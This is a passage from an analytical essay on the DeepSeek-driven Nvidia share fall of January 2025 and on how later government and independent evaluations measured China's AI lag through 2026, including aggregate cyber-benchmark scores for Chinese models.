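| GE Vernova | −21.5% | Makes power equipment |
| Constellation Energy | −20.8% | Sells electricity, much of it nuclear |
| Nvidia | −17% | Designs AI chips |
| SOX index of chipmakers | −9.1% | Make and design chips |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | Develops models and rents out computing |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | Rents out computing and backs OpenAI |
| Amazon | +0.2% | Rents out computing and backs Anthropic |
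| Meta | +1.9% | Develops open-weight models |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | Develops open-weight models in China |
| Apple | +3.3% | Spends comparatively little on AI |

The share-price moves suggest that investors feared lower demand for chips and power more than the loss of American developers' lead. Meta's shares rose, even though its Llama models were the best-known American open-weight models and DeepSeek had just given away a better one. Meta planned to spend at least $65 billion that year, mostly on AI infrastructure, and would gain if models needed fewer chips. Vistra, a power company, doesn't compete with any Chinese company, yet it lost a larger share of its value than Nvidia. Alphabet's fall is harder to interpret, because cheap rivals could hurt both its models and its cloud business.

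Most other companies had a good day. According to Milwaukee Independent, the majority of American shares rose, and the Dow Jones index gained 0.7%.

Nvidia's shares took three weeks to recover. They regained some of the loss the next day, and The Japan Times (2025) reported that on 18 February they traded above $143, higher than just before the fall. They then dropped to about $94 in April, which Quartz's *Nvidia stock hits a record* attributes to trade restrictions, Chinese competition and a broader retreat from technology shares. Leswing's *Nvidia shares hit record* reports that they closed at a record $154.31 in late June. A year after the fall, they were 58% above the price they had fallen to, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

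### Old facts, new audience

DeepSeek had published V3's training cost on 26 December. Eleven days later, on 6 January, Nvidia closed at what was then a record price. DeepSeek released R1 on a US public holiday, and American markets then traded for four full days before the Monday of the fall. Investors had therefore had access to the cost figure that supposedly overturned the economics of AI for a month, and to R1 for a week.

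Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* cites this delay as evidence against the usual explanation, that DeepSeek caused the fall. It also points out that DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia's chips, so DeepSeek's success was not obviously bad for Nvidia. The delay does need explaining, but the second objection is weaker, because a supplier loses sales when even a loyal customer needs far fewer chips.

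More people began paying attention to R1 in the days after its release. Donald Trump's inauguration, held the same day, at first overshadowed the release, according to Inquirer Business' *Low-cost Chinese AI jolts Silicon Valley*. People had downloaded DeepSeek's app 1.6 million times by Saturday 25 January. On Sunday it overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, a ranking that investors could see without reading AI research.

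Investors were also sharing a 12,000-word essay by Jeffrey Emanuel, a programmer and former hedge-fund analyst, on why Nvidia's shares were too expensive. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, he published it on Friday 24 January and counted 35 readers the next day. Then two well-known investors, Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant, shared it with a combined 4.4 million followers. DeepSeek was only part of his case. As Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) explains, he used it to show how much competition there could be in AI, and several of Nvidia's biggest customers were already designing their own chips.

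Widespread attention can lower a share price even after investors have taken the facts into account, because an investor who expects others to sell has a reason to sell first. That weekend, everyone could see that others were reading about DeepSeek. Wong Kok Hoong, a trader at the bank Maybank, called Nvidia "a crowded trade" and said DeepSeek had given people a reason to get out, according to Daily Sabah's *Making waves in US, China's DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on App Store*. Technology shares were also expensive. Vishnoi and Hsu (2025), in *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership*, put the Nasdaq 100 at 27 times its companies' expected profits, above its three-year average of 24. Several of those companies were due to report results that week.

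The fall may also have increased public attention to DeepSeek, because press coverage of it reached people who would never have heard of the company otherwise. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) reports that Google searches for DeepSeek in the United States jumped on the day of R1's release, climbed all week and peaked on 28 January, the day after the fall.

### Could something else have caused it?

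The most obvious rival explanation for the fall is Trump's threat that same Monday to put tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia's chips come from. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) reports the threat but doesn't give the hour. Vishnoi and Hsu found that Nvidia was already down more than 5% in overnight trading at about 12:20 a.m. in New York, so the threat is very unlikely to have started the fall. Apple's shares rose, even though it also depends on Taiwanese chips.

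Neither of the two academic papers isolates how much of Nvidia's 17% fall DeepSeek caused. Taboga reports plain price changes and warns that other news, such as company results, could have made them larger or smaller. Zhao does more to remove the effect of other news by calculating abnormal returns. An abnormal return is the difference between a share's actual return and the return expected from movements in the whole market, in small companies relative to large ones, and in cheap shares relative to expensive ones.

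Between 21 and 28 January, AI developers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. Other American companies that had talked a lot about generative AI in their calls with investors did about 1.2% better than those that had not. Zhao calculates that this difference was worth some $200 billion to the 733 companies that had talked a lot about it, about a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. Investors seem to have expected the companies that use AI to gain part of what AI suppliers would lose.

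Zhao also sorted companies by how much they had talked about tariffs, and then by how much they had talked about the presidential election, and found no similar effect. These checks make it less likely that Trump's return to office explains the gain among AI users. They don't test the cause of the suppliers' loss. The best evidence on that is still that the companies whose shares fell furthest that Monday had the most to lose from a cut in spending on data centres.

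### What a 17% fall can and can't tell us

A share price is a forecast of profits, and Nvidia's was very sensitive to small changes in that forecast. Suppose, crudely, that a company pays out all its profits and that they grow at the same rate forever. Then:

price ÷ next year's profit = 1 ÷ (return investors require − growth rate)

Nvidia traded at about 33 times its expected profits. If investors required a return of 10% a year, that price implied annual growth of about 7%. Cutting the growth rate to 6.4% lowers the multiple to about 28, a fall of 17%. A small change in investors' expectations, little more than half a percentage point of growth, could therefore account for the $589 billion loss.

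That formula does not depend on whether China is three months or three years behind. An American start-up that matched o1 at V3's reported cost should have frightened Nvidia's shareholders just as much. A Chinese model that matched o1 at o1's cost would have shortened the lag without giving those shareholders much reason to sell. Taboga found that when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, at prices much closer to American ones, rival Chinese developers' shares fell far more than Nvidia's.

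Coverage mixed the two questions from the start. Vishnoi and Hsu's article, published before the New York market opened that Monday, was mostly about spending on chips, but it also said R1 challenged the notion that Chinese AI was "years behind", without saying who held that notion. After Nvidia's shares fell, the size of the loss made it look as though the lag had shrunk just as much.

### The case for selling

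Investors had good reason to sell even if they doubted some of the claims about DeepSeek. A one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth half as much would justify a 17% fall, even if its value was otherwise unchanged. Nvidia also relied on a few very large customers. Vey-Sern Ling of the private bank Union Bancaire Privée told Bloomberg that DeepSeek could "potentially derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain" because a handful of companies did most of the spending.

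Those companies might have wondered whether leading was worth the money. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Meyer that investors were selling because they thought a fast follower could capture many of the gains. In that case, he said, spending ten times as much to be at the frontier "just isn't worth it", though he added that nobody knew whether it was true. The argument holds even if DeepSeek's costs were normal for a follower, as long as following is much cheaper than leading, which V3 and R1 did suggest.

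Some analysts who knew Nvidia well thought the fall was at least partly justified. The research company Morningstar kept its fair-price estimate at $130 a share. Nvidia had traded at about $143 before the fall and closed just under $119 after it, so by that estimate the shares went from overpriced to underpriced, and roughly half of the fall was a correction. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran lowered his valuation and said DeepSeek had "changed the AI story", according to Barchart. He expected the market to split between cheap, interchangeable AI products and premium ones.

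### The reply: cheaper AI, more chips

Huang thought investors had misread R1. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a more general argument, known to economists as the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for many more purposes. If AI behaves like steam power, a method that needs fewer chips per task can increase total chip purchases.

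Whether demand for chips rises depends on how much more work people want done at the lower price. Suppose each task needs a tenth as many chips. If people then ask for 20 times as much work, demand for chips doubles. If they ask for only five times as much, it halves. In January 2025 nobody could know which would happen, so the paradox was a reason to doubt that the share-price fall was justified, but it didn't prove the fall was a mistake.

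Demand did rise. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly use of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, grew 14-fold in the year after R1. Use of the leading American companies' closed models grew almost as fast. Insurance Journal reported that by January 2026, analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to spend about $475 billion on data centres and other investment that year.

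Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice, but the figures don't show that lower prices caused it. Models also improved greatly, reasoning models use more computing for each answer, and OpenRouter may have become more popular. The figures do show that the loss investors feared in January 2025 hadn't happened by 2026, though the fear could still have been reasonable at the time.

### A wake-up call without a number

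On the evening of the fall, much of the public discussion moved from chip demand to national rivalry. At a meeting in Florida, Trump told Republican members of Congress that DeepSeek's release should be "a wake-up call for our industries", according to DW. Fortune reported that he also called it "a positive" because he hoped American companies could find the same method instead of "spending billions and billions". Like investors, he talked mainly about cost, and he did not estimate how far China lagged in AI.

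IT Brew's *DeepSeek arrives, shakes up AI market* (2025) records that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January. That was the day before the fall, so he wasn't reacting to it, although he may have helped to alarm the market. The comparison suits American surprise much better than China's actual position, because the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit in 1957 before the United States had launched one, whereas R1 came out after OpenAI's o1. Andreessen sounded more delighted than afraid, calling R1 "one of the most amazing and impressive breakthroughs". His firm invests in start-ups that build on other companies' models, so a strong free model was good for part of his business.

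David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive". He was confident in America but said "we can't be complacent". He did not say in either remark how far ahead he thought America was, or whether R1 had changed his mind. That June he put Chinese models three to six months behind, but there is no earlier figure to measure a revision against.

Members of Congress focused mostly on what to restrict. Within days, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the White House to consider controlling exports of Nvidia's H20. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off most American cooperation with China on AI. These lawmakers treated R1 as a reason for urgency, but their proposals didn't depend on a specific estimate of how many months China lagged.

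OpenAI came closest to giving an estimate. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on the government's AI plan, it said that America still led but that DeepSeek showed the lead was narrow and shrinking. It gave no figure for the lead. OpenAI knew better than almost anyone how far ahead the unreleased American models were, since its own o3 had not yet been released. But the submission also asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted work, and a shrinking lead strengthened the case for both. On the day of the share-price fall, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called R1 "impressive" and said he would bring forward some releases.

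### One model, four policies

People used R1 to argue for policies that conflict with one another:

| Policy | Who drew it from R1 | Argument | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter export controls | Dario Amodei, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi | China has the engineers, so chips are the remaining advantage | DeepSeek kept up despite the controls |
| Looser export controls | Jensen Huang | Controls push China to develop its own technology | DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's chips |
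| Less regulation | David Sacks | Safety rules held American companies back | American companies led while the rules applied |
| More public spending | Eric Schmidt | America needs more infrastructure to stay ahead | R1 seemed to show that less hardware was enough |

Sacks said R1 proved that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's rules on AI safety, because China had no similar restrictions. But Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. The timing also weakens Sacks's argument, because OpenAI released o1 and announced o3 while Biden's rules were in force, and Trump revoked them on the same day that DeepSeek released R1.

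In Meyer's article, more people predicted an increase in public spending than argued for one. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, expected R1 to lead to more federal investment in AI research and infrastructure. Itamar Friedman, who runs an Israeli software start-up, wanted the money to go to smaller companies and universities, since leading research now seemed to need fewer chips than people had thought. R1's low cost supports his proposal more directly than it supports a call for bigger data centres.

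The dispute over export controls was harder to settle, because R1 came too early to be a good test of them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that access to the best chips was a bigger obstacle than money, which suggests that the controls were having some effect. But Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that they had so far reduced China's capacity for training models by only 10% to 15%, and might need another year or two to bite. In the simple model that relates computing to delay, with computing growing fivefold and efficiency threefold each year, a loss of 15% gives:

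ln(1 ÷ 0.85) ÷ ln(5 × 3) ≈ 0.06 years, or about three weeks

A loss of 10% gives two weeks. If Bresnick was right, the quality of a Chinese model in January 2025 could not have been much evidence of whether the controls would work.

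## How the estimates compare with measurements up to December 2026

Most estimates made in 2025 were roughly right. Nearly all fell between three and ten months, and Epoch AI's average lag for 2023 to 2025 is seven months, with a range of four to 14. Because the lag varies so much, a stricter test is to calculate it on the date of each estimate from Epoch AI's scores from the end of 2025, using the two counting methods that gave 1.5 and 4.3 months for R1.

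| Estimate | Months since an American model first passed the level of China's best | Age in months of the newest frontier American model that China's best had beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, January 2025: seven to ten months | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Ruth Porat, January 2025: "a year-plus" | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Kai-Fu Lee, March 2025: about three months in some core technologies | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Recorded Future, May 2025: three to six months | About 5 | About 8 |
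| David Sacks, June 2025: three to six months | About 6 | About 9 |
| Jensen Huang, December 2025: about six months | 7.6 | 8.3 |

In the first row, V3 counts as China's best model because Amodei based his estimate on it, and the score is the separate one Epoch AI later gave the original version of V3. The low end of his range matches the longer count, so the rest of the range is too long. People who gave figures after R1 tended to underestimate the lag slightly. Porat's figure is far too long for public models.

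China's lag fell to 3.3 months in July 2025, when Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking, then grew again because no Chinese model clearly improved on it before the new year. The lag therefore grew less steadily during 2025 than the first column might suggest. The 7.6-month lag in Huang's row depends on a small difference in scores. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, DeepSeek's V3.2, which came out two days before he spoke, is 0.8 points below OpenAI's o3. If that counts as a match, as it would under Epoch AI's one-point rule, the lag is 3.9 months.

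### Eight months for DeepSeek V4

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported on 1 May that DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). Even so, V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated.

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, where statisticians use item response theory to compare students and questions on one scale. Each model gets a number for ability and each task a number for difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

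chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. This lets it compare models that were tested on different sets of benchmarks. Its long-run comparison of the two countries covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks, although V4 was tested on only nine.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. These are the results on the nine tests, as percentages:

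| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (translating software into another programming language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
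| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on the first three tests and by at most seven on the other six. CAISI weights five subjects equally, but hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test each, so the three tests on which V4 did badly carry half the total weight. Someone who cares mainly about science and mathematics could reasonably consider the eight-month estimate too long.

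The method also assumes that a single number describes how good a model is at everything, which doesn't suit a model that nearly equals the leader in mathematics but falls far behind in hacking. CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the exercises. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench or the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used, because neither set is public.

The private questions are also the best part of the evaluation, since a model can't have trained on questions its developer has never seen. V4 did badly on both private tests. This would be expected if public tests overstate the abilities of models from developers that are behind, but the two private tests also require different skills from the rest. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't choose them based on V4's results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond to rule out errors in how it ran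 the model.

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found V4 comparable on 70 short hacking tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. Estimates of V4's lag therefore range from two to eight months, depending on who sets the test.

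That same May, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models only four months behind, which seemed to contradict CAISI. Part of the difference comes from how the lag is counted. Epoch AI's scores place Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, between GPT-5, then eight months old, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. CAISI described V4 by the age of the model it had matched, also GPT-5. If CAISI had counted from the first American model to surpass that level, it could have reported much the same result as a five-month lag.

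### Gaps in per cent

Stanford University's figure of 2.7% for the gap between the top American and Chinese models measures a difference in leaderboard ratings rather than time, so it can't be compared directly with an estimate of eight months. If the leaderboard uses chess-style ratings and the leaders are near 1,500, the gap is about 40 points, and voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage itself means very little, because such ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes.

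Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, also measures the gap as a percentage. It reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) that Chinese models' performance shortfall fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. The main reason was GLM-5.2, a Zhipu AI model that topped a ranking for programming agents. UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and found it four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on the simulated network attack, lags that can't be worked out from the 6% figure.

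### Kimi K3 and the second DeepSeek moment

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The reaction resembled that of January 2025, except that an official test came within a week.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened by saying that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". The evidence was mostly public voting on Arena, where K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. In the general text ranking, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 came out in June. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The article discloses that his newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, belongs to Alibaba, whose own new model was part of the story.

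The estimate of "weeks" had some basis. Moonshot itself said K3 still trailed Fable 5 overall. If K3 belonged between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, an American model had first passed its level just over five weeks earlier. The same method gave R1 a lag of six weeks, and it probably understates K3's lag, as it did R1's.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was impressed by K3's scores but suspicious of them. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) described a brittleness that suggested "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to do well on popular tests at the expense of other work. Anthropic competes with K3's developer, but others could test his suspicion.

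Investors reacted less sharply than they did to R1. Gordon (2026) reports in the Fortune article *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that the main index of chipmakers fell 1.6%, compared with 9.1% on 27 January 2025. Shares in Moonshot's Chinese rival Zhipu AI fell 40% in two days.

Gordon also writes that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value and briefly fell behind Apple as the world's most valuable company. That figure is suspiciously close to the $589 billion that Nvidia lost in one day in January 2025. It's hard to see how one of the largest chipmakers could lose so much in a day when the whole index fell by only 1.6%. Gordon doesn't date the loss, so it may have built up over several days, or the figure may be the 2025 loss reported under the wrong year. The reported loss shouldn't count as evidence of a second crash unless another source confirms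 it.

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, responded the day after the launch. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, he complained about bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race", he wrote. As with R1, he used the launch to argue against regulation and gave no figure for the lag. Much of what he objected to was recent or only proposed, so it can't explain much of how Moonshot got so close. K3 could at most support a warning about what such rules might do later.

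### What the testers found

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which the British and American governments published on 23 July 2026, tested only hacking and found K3 "significantly below" the best American models.

One test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Models earn credit for each stage of an attack, and the last stage is running any code they choose on the target machine. K3 never reached that stage, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. K3 scored 32.2% overall, and the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

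The other test was the simulated attack on a corporate network that UK AISI had used on V4. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times.

The text of this assessment gives no lag in months, though people often quote it as showing six. The figure comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In an interview with its president, Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire said the assessment put K3 "likely closer to six months behind" in hacking. He may have read the figure off a chart that plots the models' scores against time. K3's position on that chart is uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench,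 while the other models' scores draw on more tests. McGuire wants the US government to ban Chinese models from American business and cut their developers off from American computing power, so he had no obvious reason to understate the threat from China.

In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* contrasted this remark with K3's benchmark scores to show how quickly an American lead can shrink, but those scores didn't measure hacking. If McGuire's six-month reading is right, K3 was at the short end of Amodei's range and didn't contradict it.

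Amodei's forecast was less accurate for general ability. Gordon reports that Amodei and others had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for at least another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3 that scores higher than Fable 5 on the index that the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka uses to track open models. So even if K3 was not as close as it looked, China reached that level about two months before the earliest date that Amodei and Musk had in mind.

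### Six to 18 months, according to DeepSeek's founder

A week after K3's launch, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng put China's lag at six to 18 months, one of the longest estimates of the year. He blamed limited computing power, not a lack of talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*).

Liang's estimate of eighteen months is too long for public models in general. In January 2025, eighteen months before Liang spoke, the best public American model was o1, and an Alibaba model had passed it by July 2025. Liang may have been counting unreleased American models, or thinking of the tasks at which Chinese models are weakest.

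His explanation is more convincing than his upper figure. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. In the simple model that turns a shortage of computing into a delay, with computing growing fivefold and efficiency threefold each year, that ratio gives:

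ln(7.2) ÷ ln(5 × 3) ≈ 0.73 years, or about nine months

Individual Chinese companies face bigger shortages. OpenAI spent between 23 and 35 times as much on research computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI did, which is equivalent to a lag of 14 to 16 months. Liang's range is therefore close to the lag expected from the chip shortage alone. Most measured lags are shorter, probably because companies that are behind copy published methods, train on the leaders' outputs and rent computing power abroad.

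It is hard to say whose interests Liang's estimate serves. It excuses DeepSeek for trailing by pointing to a lack of chips, and it supports a request for more computing from Beijing or from investors. It may also have made K3, a domestic rival's success, seem less impressive. But it implies that export controls work, which helps their supporters in Washington, and no Chinese developer can want that. It could lead customers to conclude that they can get something better from an American company. Liang had named chips as his main obstacle even before R1, when DeepSeek had less reason to make excuses. His estimate deserves some weight because it goes partly against his interests, though he gave no test that would show where in such a wide range the lag falls.

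### From three months to nine

After K3, Mozilla estimated in September that China's open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, scored about as well as the closed frontier had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced this result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

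| Source | Date in 2026 | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | Four months on average since January |
| CAISI | May | V4 Pro and the American frontier, five subjects | About eight months |
| UK AISI | July | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Four to seven months |
| McGuire, on the joint assessment | Summer | Kimi K3 and the best American models, hacking | About six months |
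| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier | Four months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | Six to seven months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | 93 days |

Several of these compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. This makes little difference in practice because the best open-weight models have been Chinese. The best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as K3.1 Pro.

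The choice of which ability to test makes much more difference. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind on general ability, and McGuire puts the same model about six months behind in hacking. Hacking requires a model to carry out a long plan without mistakes, and V4's results also show a weakness there. UK AISI found that the hacking lag had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Barry's October estimate of six to seven months doesn't prove that the lag widened again, because Epoch AI used different tests. UK AISI also gave every model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4, so the lag could be shorter for an attacker on a fixed budget.

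The measured lag also depends on which date is used. K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days simply because another 29 days had passed. For the original K3, Raschka also counts to the release of the weights, which gives a lag of 95 days. People could already use the model 11 days earlier, and counting to that date would give 84 days.

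Even the same rule can give very different results on different indexes. Raschka uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and looks for the first day when a closed model equalled or beat the open one. For R1 he gets 130 days, which goes back to the release of o1-preview and o1-mini. On Epoch AI's index, R1 beat both of those models and the same rule gives 46 days, so R1 evidently ranks lower on the Artificial Analysis index. On that index R1 wasn't unusually close to the frontier for an open-weight model, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been only 71 days behind in July 2024.

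In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware on 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, local chips that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. The nine-month figure is a forecast, so it doesn't conflict with Raschka's 93 days. McGuire also expected the American lead to grow over the following year.

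All of these lags were measured while the leaders kept advancing and the followers could learn from them. On Epoch AI's index, the best public score rose from 159 in April 2026 to 174 in November, nearly twice the usual pace, and Chinese developers stayed within months of it. They may have sped up through their own research, or because each American release gave them a better model to learn from and showed which methods worked. McGuire says the White House has accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American models. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese developers could catch up within months and keep advancing if they depended mostly on their own research, but would slow down as they ran out of things to copy if they depended mostly on copying. Today's lag would be the same in either case. McGuire fears that strict American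 safety rules would let China catch up, but he also thinks China is becoming more reliant on American technology, and no one can tell from a six-month lag which of these would matter more.
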